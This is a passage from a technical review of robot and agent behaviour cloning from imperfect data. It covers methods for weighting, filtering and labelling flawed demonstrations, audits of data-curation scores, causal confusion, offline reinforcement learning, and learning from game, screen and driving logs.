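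The policy succeeded between 60% and 80% of the time on unseen tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them. On tasks in the training data, it often succeeded more than 90% of the time. It folded a shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms in 80% of attempts, although all the folding data came from other robots, mostly lighter ones. Ten experienced operators, controlling those arms for this task for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

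Ai and colleagues caution that they cannot be sure which tasks were unseen. They left earlier policies' rollouts from generalisation tests out of π0.7's training data, but the data may still contain related movements under another label or as an incidental part of another task. Similar kitchen appliances did appear in the human videos and in outside datasets. The 60% to 80% therefore applies to tasks that nobody deliberately recorded, some of which may closely resemble recorded ones.

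The researchers argue that generalising to new tasks consists of recombining familiar pieces, and that the practical benefit is the same either way. That is reasonable for a user who wants a chore done without collecting more data. It is less helpful for predicting how the policy would do on a task unlike anything in its data, because the tests do not measure how much each task differed from the most similar recording.

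## Filtering, weighting and labelling flawed demonstrations

π0.7's developers trained it on failures and clumsy recordings, but they also told it which recordings those were. A team with mixed-quality data can instead make the poor recordings count for less in training, or leave them out. All three approaches need information about quality that the recordings alone may not supply, such as a few trusted demonstrations, the results of rollouts or a person's judgement.

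### Making good actions count for more

Suppose a team has a few expert demonstrations and a large pool of recordings of unknown quality. Ideally, it would train on unlimited expert data. Write E(o, a) for how often an observation and action occur together in expert behaviour, and D(o, a) for how often they do so in the pool. The training objective on expert data is then

Σ E(o, a) log π(a | o) = Σ D(o, a) × [E(o, a) / D(o, a)] × log π(a | o)

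The right-hand side is an average over the pool, with each recorded pair weighted by the density ratio E/D. With the correct weights, cloning the pool gives the same policy as cloning the expert.

In a situation that is equally common in both datasets, the experts might always choose action A, while the pooled recordings show A 40% of the time and B 60%. Plain cloning gives B a probability of 0.6, so a policy that takes the most probable action always chooses B. The density ratio is 1/0.4 = 2.5 for A and 0/0.6 = 0 for B. Weighting by this ratio raises A's share to 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, so the policy always chooses A.

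The advantage over training on the expert demonstrations alone is more data. If the pool contains 1,000 recordings of this situation, the policy can learn A from 400 of them, which probably cover more robot and object positions than a few expert recordings.

In practice, E and D are unknown. The usual way to estimate their ratio is to train a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes expert pairs from pool pairs. If it is trained on equal numbers of both, its best output is c = E/(E + D), and the weight is c/(1 − c). For action A, c is 1/1.4 = 0.714, so the weight is 0.714/0.286 = 2.5, as before.

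Discriminator weighting assumes that the trusted demonstrations are good and that they overlap with the pool. If the experts never entered a situation, every action recorded there has a weight of zero, including sound recoveries. RISE tried to fill this gap by valuing play actions that led back to the expert's path. A discriminator with only a few expert examples may also learn to recognise irrelevant details, such as the lighting on the day of recording, and give good pool actions too little weight. Rare actions are also a problem, because if the right action makes up 1% of the pool, its weight is 100 and a handful of recordings determines what the policy does.

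ILEED, introduced by Beliaev and colleagues (2022) in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, needs no trusted set, but it does need to know who recorded what. It models each demonstrator as a mixture of a shared skilled policy π* and random choice:

πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / n

Here n is the number of possible actions and ρᵢ(s) is demonstrator i's skill in situation s, from 0 to 1. Training jointly estimates the skills and the skilled policy that make the recordings most probable. Skill depends on the situation, so an operator can be good at grasping but poor at insertion.

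Suppose there are five actions, and the skilled policy always chooses A. Ann chooses A 90% of the time and Ben 30%, with their other choices spread evenly. Their skills are then 0.875 and 0.125. When Ann chooses A, the chance that the choice came from skill rather than luck is 0.875/0.9, or 97%. For Ben, it is 0.125/0.3, or 42%. Ben's recordings of A therefore get less than half the weight of Ann's in training the skilled policy, and recordings of other actions get zero weight.

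This model relaxes the assumption that most of the data are good, because one consistent demonstrator can outweigh several erratic ones. But it treats unskilled behaviour as random, so it cannot distinguish skill from a bad habit that most operators share, such as grasping the jug by its lid.

Counter-BC, from Sagheb and Losey's *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), works without a set of trusted demonstrations or a record of who gave each one. It assumes that people meant to show one simple, consistent policy and that each recorded action is close to the intended one. Training may replace a recorded action with a nearby one if that makes the policy more consistent. For example, if an operator steers by 28, 33, 29 and 35 degrees in the same situation, and training can move each angle by up to 5 degrees, it can replace all four with the same angle, anywhere from 30 to 33 degrees. Without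 these replacements, a policy that samples its actions would reproduce the variation.

The distance Counter-BC permits determines which differences it treats as noise. If it were 30 degrees, 30-degree turns to the left and right around the post could both become "straight ahead". A small distance avoids this but leaves large mistakes uncorrected. Counter-BC also cannot correct an error that every recording shares, since the recordings are already consistent.

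### Letting rollouts choose the demonstrations

Filtering is simpler than weighting because it only keeps or discards each demonstration, but choosing the score to filter by is difficult. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, point out that some successful demonstrations show strategies that a robot cannot reliably copy, such as gripping a spoon by the edge of its bowl. People may not notice the problem, but it becomes apparent when the policy tries the strategy.

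Their method, Demo-SCORE, works as follows:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations and run it at several points during training.
2. For each of these points except the last, train a small classifier to predict from the robot's state whether a rollout will succeed.
3. Keep the classifier that best predicts the outcomes of rollouts from the last point.
4. Score each demonstration by the average success probability that this classifier gives to its states.
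5. Discard demonstrations that score below the classifier's average on the rollouts that trained it, and train a new policy on the rest.

The researchers tested Demo-SCORE on a simulated task, fitting a square nut over a peg, using six mixtures of demonstrations from a proficient person and two scripts that grasped the nut in different places. Every demonstration succeeded, but policies trained on all the data succeeded in 79.9% of rollouts on average. Adding successful rollouts to the training data raised this to 88.2%, and filtering with Demo-SCORE raised it to 94.4%. With only ten rollouts from each of the earlier points and 50 from the last to train the classifier, success was still 92.0%. Choosing the classifier without step 3 reduced success to 88.5%, because the classifier could overfit to one policy's rollouts.

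On four real tasks, filtering raised success by almost 30 percentage points on average. For picking up a strawberry, it tended to drop demonstrations that approached from above instead of from the side. But the method learns from the difference between successes and failures, so it needs some of each. Chen and colleagues warn that it may narrow the range of states in the data. They recommend it for the final stage of training rather than for pretraining, where wide coverage may matter more.

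A classifier of this kind finds states that go with failure, which may not be the cause of it. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, instead estimate how each demonstration affected the actions that the policy took. The score of a demonstration ξ is

score(ξ) = average over rollouts τ of R(τ) × I(τ, ξ)

R is 1 for a successful rollout and −1 for a failed one. I, the influence of demonstration ξ, is how fast the average log-probability of the rollout's actions would rise if training gave ξ slightly more weight. The method estimates I without retraining, from the direction in which each recorded action moves the network's parameters.

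Suppose a policy succeeds in 15 rollouts and fails in 10. A demonstration has an average influence of 0.02 on the successful rollouts and 0.05 on the failed ones. Its score is (15 × 0.02 − 10 × 0.05)/25 = −0.008, so the demonstration encourages failures more than successes and is a candidate for removal.

In one experiment, a robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if nothing lay on top and vertically otherwise. Most horizontal pulls in the recordings had a white background, so the policy could predict the action from the background. With a white background at test time, the policy often pulled horizontally even when another book was stacked on top, and it succeeded 44% of the time. Filtering with CUPID removed many of the recordings that caused this habit and raised success to 84%. Demo-SCORE appeared to treat the stacked book as the cause of failure, because its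 presence distinguished the failed rollouts.

CUPID takes about as much computation as training the policy, and its estimates are noisy when there are few rollouts. Its ranking of demonstrations stabilised after 25 to 50 rollouts on two simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. Demonstrations chosen using a small diffusion policy also improved π0, a much larger pretrained policy, so a team may not have to repeat the calculation on its largest network.

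### When a quality score removes the wrong recordings

Other scores need no rollouts. DemInf, by Hejna and colleagues (2025), uses the mutual information between situations S and actions A:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H measures how unpredictable something is. The score is high when a demonstrator's actions vary between situations but are predictable within each. This fits the earlier advice that demonstrators should respond consistently while the situations vary.

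On robomimic data from operators of uneven skill, DemInf kept more of the skilled operators' demonstrations than the other filters did. Yet Agia and colleagues found that diffusion policies trained on CUPID's selection did at least as well as those trained on DemInf's. A version of CUPID that gave equal weight to its original score and a consistency score did best, and in three of five comparisons it beat selecting demonstrations by the operators' known skill levels. Operator skill is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to which demonstrations help a policy.

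CUPID ranks demonstrations but does not determine how many to keep, and the best number also depended on the task. For lifting a cube, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough. For a task in which two arms pass an object between them, the best policies used less than a third of the 300 demonstrations. On the Square task, removing almost any demonstration lowered success, which agrees with the finding that adding the Worse operators' recordings to those of the Better operators helped.

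A consistency score can be harmful when the less consistent strategy is the one that works. In another CUPID experiment, a robot had to place a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest picked it up and repositioned it first. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable but was invisible to the robot. The policy trained on all the data always slid the bin and always failed.

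CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and the retrained policies succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. DemInf scored the pick-and-place demonstrations as poorer because their movements varied more, so its policy kept sliding. The version of CUPID with the added consistency score had the same result, even though it also used the failed rollouts. Demo-SCORE could not run because there were no successes to compare with the failures.

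If a team has some demonstrations that it trusts, it can score the others by how much they help a policy predict the trusted ones. *Quality over Quantity* (QoQ; Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) calculates the direction in which training on each recorded action would push the network's parameters. An action's score is the greatest similarity between its direction and that of any trusted action. Using the greatest similarity instead of the average means that a grasp is compared with other grasps, so irrelevant movements don't affect its score. A demonstration's score is the average of its actions' scores.

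In simulation, the researchers tested QoQ on robomimic's 100 successful and 100 deliberately failed demonstrations of moving a can, with ten other successes as the trusted set. The policy trained on QoQ's selection succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best rival method. On a real robot grasping a banana, with 60 successes and 40 failures in the data, the success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%. In both tests, the researchers kept as many demonstrations as there were true successes, a number that a team with an unchecked log would not know.

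QoQ worked less well when it selected individual actions instead of whole demonstrations. It chose many near-identical moments of grasping and dropped reaching movements and some of the different ways to succeed. Demo-SCORE did almost as well when it filtered short chunks of a recording (93.4%) as when it filtered whole demonstrations (94.4%). This may be because it removes only the chunks with low predicted success, while QoQ keeps only the actions with the highest scores.

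### Two audits of common scores

Many teams use scores that are easier to compute, such as how smooth a movement is or how unusual its actions are. In June 2026, two studies by the same author tested whether such scores identify the recordings that harm a policy.

In the first, the pick-and-place experiment, Bedi spoiled 40% of the demonstrations. Seven scores ranked the recordings without using the labels. One way to grade a score is by the probability that it ranks a random clean recording above a random defective one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows some of the results for recordings in which the gripper let go too early. Every policy was trained on 150 demonstrations, so the amount of data does not affect the comparison.

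| Filter | Chance of ranking clean above defective | Success of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, using the hidden labels | 1 | 62.7% |
| Distance to the most similar recordings | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Agreement with the average path | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| None | – | 36.0% |
| Unusual actions (isolation forest) | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Smoothness | 0.24 | 27.3% |

The best score closed less than half of the gap to perfect filtering. Smoothness ranked the defective recordings above the clean ones more often than not. Filtering by it may therefore be worse than not filtering, though the drop is within the variation between the three training runs. Scores based only on actions could not find the early releases because, Bedi explains, the error shows in where the arm went, not in how it moved.

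The scores ranked differently on shaky and truncated recordings. The isolation forest picked these out almost perfectly (0.97), and filtering with it raised success from 55.3% to 71.3%, close to the 72.0% reached with perfect filtering. A score based on how much the actions varied ranked recordings in exactly the wrong order, because it counted shaking as useful exploration. A score that works for one defect can therefore be useless for another, although the experiment's design exaggerates the contrast, because one kind of defect was chosen to be visible in the actions and the other only in the path.

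The second audit, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026), used a more realistic simulator and a harder mixture. In 64 of the 80 demonstrations of moving a bowl to a plate, the robot dropped the bowl early. A policy trained on all 80 succeeded in 3.3% of rollouts, while a policy trained on only the 16 clean demonstrations succeeded in 93.3%.

Several scores seemed to detect the defects perfectly because they were measuring the length of the recordings. Successful recordings ended after about 325 steps, while defective ones ran to the limit of 500. Cutting every recording to 324 steps lowered one of these scores from 1.0 to 0.44 and another from 1.0 to 0.64. The same problem could arise in any log where failures run until a time limit.

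After this correction, how well a score detected flawed demonstrations did not predict the policy's success. A score based on when the gripper opened was the best detector, at 0.80, but led to only 13.3% success. Agreement with the average clean path was a weaker detector, at 0.64, but led to 90.0% success.

This experiment is better evidence that detection scores can mislead than that any particular filter works. Three of the scores, including the one based on the average path, used demonstrations already known to be clean, which makes them closer to QoQ than to a filter for unlabelled data. Each filter also kept 60 of the 80 demonstrations when only 16 were clean, so at least 44 of the 60 were defective. Even a perfect ranking would have reduced the defective share only from 80% to 73%. Such a small change raised success from 3.3% to 90.0%, which suggests that the policy was close to the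 threshold between holding the bowl and dropping it. The results for one score varied by about 40 points between training runs, which is consistent with that explanation.

Both audits support judging a filter by rollouts of a policy trained on the data it keeps. A fair test should also include a policy trained on a random subset of the same size, since removing data can itself hurt performance.

### Telling the policy how good each recording was

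Labelling keeps all the recordings and gives the policy a quality label q as an extra input. Training maximises the average of log π(a | o, q), and at test time the operator sets q to the highest rating. Suppose 60% of recordings grasp the jug by its lid and 40% by its handle, and people rated the lid grasps 2 out of 5 and the handle grasps 5. A policy that learns this pattern will use the handle whenever the label is 5, even though most recordings use the lid. The lid recordings can still teach it to recognise the jug and move towards it.

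Ai and colleagues gave π0.7 three kinds of label, which it receives as text alongside the instruction:

- Speed is the length of the recording in time steps, rounded to the nearest 500.
- Quality is a person's rating of the whole recording from 1 to 5.
- A mistake label marks stretches in which the robot made an error, such as missing a grasp. People added these labels too.

Training omitted all three labels 15% of the time and sometimes omitted individual ones, so the policy can also act without them. At test time, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a length at the 15th percentile of recording lengths for that task.

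For some difficult tasks, the researchers strengthened the labels' effect with a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step of generating an action, it compares what the policy would do with and without the labels and exaggerates the difference. With two possible actions, this amounts to

new probability ∝ π(a | o, q)^(1+β) / π(a | o)^β

If the label raises the probability of the better action from 40% to 60%, guidance with β = 1.3, the lowest setting used, raises it further to about 81%.

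To test whether labels let a policy benefit from poor data, the researchers trained eight models from scratch on recordings of people controlling robots to fold T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the recordings by the speed and quality of the folding, and made datasets from the top 30%, the top 50%, the top 80% and all of them. For each dataset, they trained one model with labels and one without.

Performance kept improving as the labelled dataset grew, even though its average quality fell, but adding the poorer recordings without labels could make the policy worse. Filtering might therefore be the best option for a team without labels, while a team with labels can gain from recordings it would otherwise discard. The experiment covers only one family of tasks and one very large model. Each step down the ranking also adds data as well as lowering its quality, so the experiment does not separate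 the effects of quantity and quality.

Labels also helped the policy learn from its own earlier attempts. Removing either the labels or the recordings of past test runs from π0.7's training lowered its performance at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. The number of successes per hour fell most.

A cruder label helped less in the Demo-SCORE experiments. On the square-nut task, Chen and colleagues trained a policy on the demonstrations and rollouts together, each labelled as a success or failure, and then conditioned it on the success label. The policy succeeded 87.1% of the time, compared with 79.9% for plain cloning and 94.4% for filtering. Unlike π0.7's ratings, this label cannot distinguish between two successes, so it could not separate the reliable grasps from the unreliable ones in the original demonstrations, which had all succeeded.

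### Using failures as something to avoid

In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) train two networks to generate actions, one from successes and the other from failed rollouts of π0.5. The two networks share one vision-language model.

Both networks take part in generating each action. At every step of turning noise into a movement, the method adjusts the success network's output, pushing it away from the failure network's. The strength of the push is

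λ = α × (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two outputs and α is a constant. If the two networks agree, the angle is zero and there is no push. This matters because a failed attempt usually begins well. A robot that later drops a cube reaches for it in much the same way as one that succeeds, and avoiding that movement would be a mistake. π0.7's mistake labels serve a similar purpose by marking only part of a recording as bad.

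The table gives success rates on two simulated tasks. The corrected failures are failed rollouts that a motion planner repaired, and the last two rows also use the original failures.

| Training and guidance | Stacking two cubes | Placing a can and a banana on a plate |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 71.3% | 39.3% |
| Adding corrected failures | 76.7% | 56.0% |
| Adding a push of fixed strength | 80.0% | 59.3% |
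| Letting the push vary | 84.7% | 71.3% |

On the longer task, the corrections and the varying push contributed about equally. Without any corrected failures, the push still raised success at standing a peg upright from 71.3% to 81.3%. On a real arm, adding the push to the same trained networks raised success at picking up a cube from 50% to 92%, with 50 trials per condition. The cube started in only five positions, so this is a small test, but it isolates the effect of the push.

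Separate networks need only a label for success or failure, which takes less work than rating every recording. However, they are less able to represent degrees of quality, such as the difference between a neat fold and a loose one.

### When a good outcome was luck

A label based on the outcome of one attempt can confuse luck with skill. Suppose operators have to put a bag in a bin. Placing it carefully works 80% of the time and throwing it works 30% of the time, but operators throw it in 80 of 100 attempts. The careful attempts then yield 16 successes and the throws yield 24. A policy that learns from these labels favours common actions, just as goal-conditioned cloning favours common detours. When asked for a success, it throws the bag 60% of the time, because 24 of the 40 successes were throws. If it always takes the most probable action, it throws every time. Filtering out the failed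 attempts and cloning the rest gives the same result.

Asking a policy for an exceptional result can make it perform worse. Suppose a throw takes 5 seconds and fails 70% of the time, while careful placing takes 20 seconds. Every recorded success in 5 seconds will show a throw, so the policy will throw when asked for that speed, and will fail 70% of the time. π0.7's labels could have this weakness too, since its prompt describes a fast recording with no mistakes, which a lucky throw also fits. A rater who judged the method as well as the result could give the throw a lower score.

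The return of an attempt is its total reward. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener et al., 2022) proves that a cloned policy given a high target return behaves near-optimally if the same action in the same situation almost always has the same result, and if the data contain that return often enough from each starting point. Robot tasks involving slippery or flexible objects may not meet the first condition. If the target return is rare or absent in the data, the policy has to extrapolate from attempts with other returns.

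Repeated attempts make luck easier to detect. Suppose a policy copies the operators and tries both methods many times, succeeding in 30% of its throws and 80% of its careful placements. CUPID counts a success as +1 and a failure as −1, so throws average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and careful placements average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The throwing demonstrations therefore tend to score badly, even though each one succeeded. Offline reinforcement learning can make the same comparison without new rollouts by estimating each action's chance of success, but only if the failed throws are still in the data.

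## What follows for learning from uncurated logs

Each new dataset of demonstrations takes work to rate, filter and correct. There are far more recordings that nobody made for training, such as video game streams, screen recordings of office software and logs of ordinary car journeys, but they lack much of what a demonstration set provides.

Researchers choose the task for each demonstration, so they know its goal. An uncurated log rarely includes its goal, and a single log may cover a dozen different goals. Goal relabelling can add goals afterwards, but only states that the recording later reached. Logs also have no quality labels and often don't mark where one attempt ends and the next begins. Video may lack the actions too, because it shows the effect of a key press but not the key press itself.

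Logs omit some of the information that demonstrators act on. A driver may brake for a cyclist who is visible in a mirror but not to the cameras, and a player may turn round after hearing footsteps. These actions look random from the images alone, so a policy trained only on those images learns to brake or turn occasionally for no visible reason.

Ordinary activity is also repetitive. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of it, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%. At those rates, the full dataset contains about 246 hours of lane changes, and a 16-hour sample contains about 29 minutes. Recording more ordinary driving is therefore a slow way to teach a rare manoeuvre. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work in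 which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones.

Naumann and colleagues also had to reconstruct the driver's goals, because their policy outputs a single path and would otherwise average the possible routes at a junction. They used maps to work out where each car later turned or changed lanes, and gave the policy that manoeuvre as a command, along with its distance and angle.

### Recovering actions that nobody recorded

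OpenAI's *Video PreTraining* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) established the usual method for video. Contractors played Minecraft for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. The researchers used these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers an action from the frames before and after it. They used the model to add action labels to about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the internet, and cloned a policy from the labelled video.

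Inferring a past action is easier than choosing the next one. If a K appears in a text box, the user almost certainly pressed the K key, but predicting that K requires knowing what the user meant to write. A model can therefore learn to label actions from a small labelled set. The labelling model in *Watch and Learn* (2025) compares two successive screenshots and outputs the type of action, its position on the screen and any text typed. Other actions become clear only much later. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* gives the example of copying text, which can't be identified until the user pastes it.

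*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) uses videos that already show the player's actions. Some players broadcast with a small picture of a gamepad in the corner of the screen that highlights the buttons they press. The researchers collected 71,000 hours of such video and trained a network to read the picture, using 8 million artificial frames with known button and joystick positions. On test recordings from six games, the network read the buttons with 96% accuracy and the joystick positions with an R² of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect.

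A policy trained on all 71,000 hours predicted "do nothing" too often. Magne and colleagues therefore kept only the segments in which the player acted in at least half of the time steps, which left about 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. The filter does not measure skill, and it probably removes some waiting that was correct, such as letting an enemy's attack pass. The researchers also hid the on-screen picture of the gamepad so that the policy could not read the player's actions from it.

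The remaining data were still noisy. The gamepad picture lags slightly behind the player. Players can also reassign the buttons, so the same button may mean "jump" in one video and "attack" in another. Even so, the policy completed some tasks in commercial games without further training. It did about as well in games that generate new levels each time as in games with fixed levels, although five runs per task may be too few to detect a moderate difference.

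To test transfer, Magne and colleagues left one game out of the training data and then fine-tuned the policy on 30 hours of it. Compared with training from scratch on the same 30 hours, this raised the completion rate by 52% in relative terms for combat and 25% for navigation, but only 5% for tasks specific to that game. Skills common to many games carried over, but the game-specific tasks still needed recordings of that game. The researchers varied the amount of fine-tuning data but not the amount of logged video, so it is unclear how many of the 40,000 hours were necessary.

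### Whether more log data helps

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of video in *VideoAgentTrek*. They collected about 10,000 hours of screen recordings, mostly software tutorials, and kept the 7,377 hours in which a cursor was visible almost continuously. One network found each action and its timing, and another inferred details such as where the user clicked. GPT-5 then wrote a short statement of intent for each action, based on the screenshots and what the presenter said around that moment. These statements replaced some of the missing information about goals.

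The labels contained many errors. In a manual check of 500 actions, the inferred details were right 66% of the time. The first network found 76% of clicks but only 8% of single key presses, which often leave little trace on the screen. It missed these key presses systematically, so labelling more video in the same way would not recover them.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on none, half or all of the resulting 1.52 million steps, and then trained each version on the same clean human demonstrations.

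| Share of the video data | Correct steps in recorded tasks | Tasks completed on a live desktop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 9.3% |
| Half | 68.1% | 13.3% |
| All | 69.3% | 15.7% |

Each half of the video raised both scores, though the second half helped less than the first. The live scores are low partly because the original model had little training in using computers and completed only 4.5% of such tasks. Some of the improvement may come from GPT-5's statements of intent, or from longer training, since the video stage used 26 billion tokens and the clean demonstrations used 8 billion.

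A similar experiment with games had a less favourable result. For *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) paid experienced players to record over 8,300 hours of gameplay with every key press and mouse movement. They trained a model on these recordings and used it to label a collection of public videos about ten times as large. Pretraining on the labelled videos before fine-tuning on the clean recordings substantially reduced held-out loss, but human judges did not significantly prefer the resulting play. Over only three runs per figure, the average lap time in a simple racing game improved from 44 to 38 seconds, while the average score in a simple shooting game fell from 28 to 24. Yue and colleagues suspect that the policy picked up movements from unrelated games.

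Standard Intelligence has worked at the largest scale. It trained its labelling model on 40,000 hours of contractors' screen recordings and used it to label 11 million hours of video. Policies trained on the machine-labelled video did better on tests of mouse control than those trained on the contractors' recordings. They improved more slowly on typing, which the company attributes to labelling noise. The contractor data ran out early in training, so the advantage on mouse tasks may come from having more data.

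Videos of people's hands are harder to learn from because they contain no motor commands to recover. According to *Pixels to Play* (2025), most robotics researchers have a network learn its own action codes, chosen to help predict the next frame. They first train a policy on these codes, then map the codes to real motor commands.

Driving logs already contain the actions, because the car records where it went. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained models on 447,000 hours of Waymo logs. They used only journeys with a trained safety driver at the wheel and left out all automated driving. They also removed duplicates and invalid or uninteresting segments. The models took five seconds of traffic as input and predicted how up to eight road users, including the car itself, would move over the next 11 seconds.

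Prediction error fell steadily as the researchers increased computing power, model size and data together. The model also drove better in simulation, where its own actions affect what happens next. In the robot experiments, by contrast, success often rose while held-out loss got worse. A likely reason for the difference is that the robot networks went through small datasets many times, while Waymo had 541 million training examples. For the same amount of computing, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it was trained on more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving models need more data because unusual situations are rare.

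A recording can also differ from live use in ways nobody would notice. Yue and colleagues compressed their recordings to save space, but the live game sent the policy uncompressed images. This changed the policy's predictions, so it predicted recorded actions well but played badly. Resizing the recorded and live images with different programs added to the problem, even though the results looked identical. Using the same program for both, and adding noise, blur and colour changes to the training images, reduced the gap.

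### When a policy copies its own last action

Most actions in a log are the same as the one before. Suppose a player switches between holding and releasing a single key every 2.5 seconds, and the computer records 20 frames a second. The action changes in 2% of frames. A policy that receives its previous action as input and repeats it will predict 98% of the log correctly, but when it takes control it will repeat its first action forever.

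This is a case of causal confusion, in which a policy bases its actions on something that accompanies the cause instead of on the cause. Yue and colleagues use the standard example of a driver who brakes for obstacles in a car with a visible brake light. An obstacle usually stays in view for many frames, so the light is on in most frames where the driver brakes. A policy that relies on the light won't brake when an obstacle first appears, and once it has started braking it won't stop.

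At high frame rates, the shortcut of relying only on the previous action hurts the training objective less. In the example with one key, also using the picture can improve the objective by at most 0.10 per frame. At two frames a second, the action would change in 20% of frames, and the maximum improvement would be 0.50.

One remedy is to leave the past out of the policy's input. Naumann and colleagues excluded the car's earlier path because it can reveal where the car is going. Magne and colleagues found no benefit from showing their policy more than one past frame. But Yue and colleagues found that a policy that sees its previous actions plays more like a person, holding a key for several frames before changing.

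They therefore tested whether larger models and more data would solve the problem. In a small experiment based on the brake example, a network saw whether an obstacle was present, whether the brake light was on and three random inputs. They measured

c = log π(brake | obstacle, no light) − log π(brake | light, no obstacle)

This number is large when the network brakes for obstacles and ignores the light. A network without non-linear layers could represent the right rule exactly, but training made no progress towards it. All the networks with non-linear layers approximately learned the rule, and deeper ones learned it faster.

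To test how much the full game policy relied on the picture, the researchers replaced some frames with frames from another scene in the same game, kept the action history, and scored the policy by how much its predictions changed. Larger models and larger datasets generally raised this score, except when data were very scarce. However, a policy that reacts to the wrong part of the picture would also score well. The score also kept rising after held-out loss began to get worse, so it does not track how well the policy generalises.

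More data is not always enough. In Park and Levine's experiments, giving policies a history of recent observations could lower their success even with a constant supply of new demonstrations. The policies may have been copying recent movements, or the longer input may have had more ways to become unfamiliar once the policy made a mistake. Park and Levine do not determine the cause.

More data can help only if the log contains moments that distinguish the cause of an action from what accompanies it. The brake example has such moments because each obstacle first appears while the light is off, and a larger log contains more of them. But if the driver brakes for a cyclist whom the camera never records, the previous action may be the best evidence in the log that the cyclist is there. More data will then teach the policy to rely more on the previous action.

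Changing how training uses the data may work better than adding more data. *Game-TARS* (2025), a game-playing model from ByteDance, uses a decaying loss intended to reduce causal confusion. Yue and colleagues also let a trained policy play until it got stuck, had a person take over, and trained on the person's corrections. These corrections made up less than 1% of their recorded data.

### Using rewards when the log has them

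Some logs record how well things went, such as a game's score or whether a delivery arrived. Offline reinforcement learning can use this information. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) sets out conditions under which offline reinforcement learning should do better than cloning.

With expert data and no further assumptions about the task, offline reinforcement learning has no general advantage over cloning. It can have one if the task has only a few critical situations, where few actions lead to success. Suppose a delivery robot crosses a wide hall and then passes through a narrow door. Cloning treats every departure from the demonstrator's path as an error. Offline reinforcement learning can use the rewards to learn that most departures in the hall don't prevent success, but that the robot needs to be precise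 at the door.

The other favourable case is noisy data on a long task, because a log with mistakes in it also shows how to recover from them. Kumar and colleagues prove that offline reinforcement learning on sufficiently noisy data can outperform cloning on the same amount of expert data in this case, provided the noisy data still contains good actions in the situations that matter. Their experiments on robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games supported both predictions.

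Advantage-filtered cloning is a compromise between the two approaches. It clones only the actions that seem better than what the policy would otherwise do. The advantage of action a in situation s is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q is the expected total reward after taking that action and V is the expected total reward from following the current policy. If the policy delivers 40% of parcels from a certain spot and a recorded action leads to delivery 70% of the time, its advantage is 0.3 and training keeps it. An action that leads to delivery 30% of the time has an advantage of −0.1, and training drops it.

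Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, tested cloning on data in which good actions are rare. They recorded programs at many stages of learning five simulated control tasks. Their hardest mixed dataset had nearly 7 million steps, of which 100,000 came from experts and 6.5 million from programs that scored below 400 out of 1,000. Plain cloning got sharply worse as they added poor data, and often failed even when all the data came from good or expert programs.

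Filtering makes training unstable when expert steps are rare. Training normally adjusts the network using small random batches, and in a batch of 500 steps from this dataset only about seven would come from an expert. After filtering, each adjustment would depend on a handful of examples. Grigsby and Qi therefore drew the policy's batches mainly from steps with a high estimated advantage, while still training the value estimates on random batches. With this change, their method learned policies that matched the best published results on some tasks, even with 65 poor steps for every expert one.

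They chose to keep or drop each action because weighting actions by e^(βA) proved hard to tune. With one way of scaling the advantages, a simulated walking robot scored 4,509 at β = 10 and 1,046 at β = 3, while a hopping robot scored 26 at β = 10 and 3,622 at β = 3. A team that can't test its policy before deploying it would have trouble choosing β.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* that weighted cloning often makes poor use of good value estimates. Moving the policy directly towards actions with higher estimated value, while penalising it for straying from the data, usually worked better. By contrast, plain cloning did better in Mediratta and colleagues' tests on many game levels. However, Kumar and colleagues' theory covers learning a single task and does not guarantee that value estimates will carry over to new levels.

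Many logs have no usable reward. Huang and colleagues point out that specifying a reward for a real robot task can take considerable expertise or information that the robot lacks. They rely instead on labels that mark expert recordings, which an uncurated log also lacks.

### Flaws that spread in language models

A robot policy trained on demonstrations that include dropped cups may drop more cups, but nobody expects it to develop unrelated faults. Fine-tuning a language model on recorded answers is also a form of behaviour cloning, in which each action is the next token (a word or part of a word), but a flaw copied this way can spread much further.

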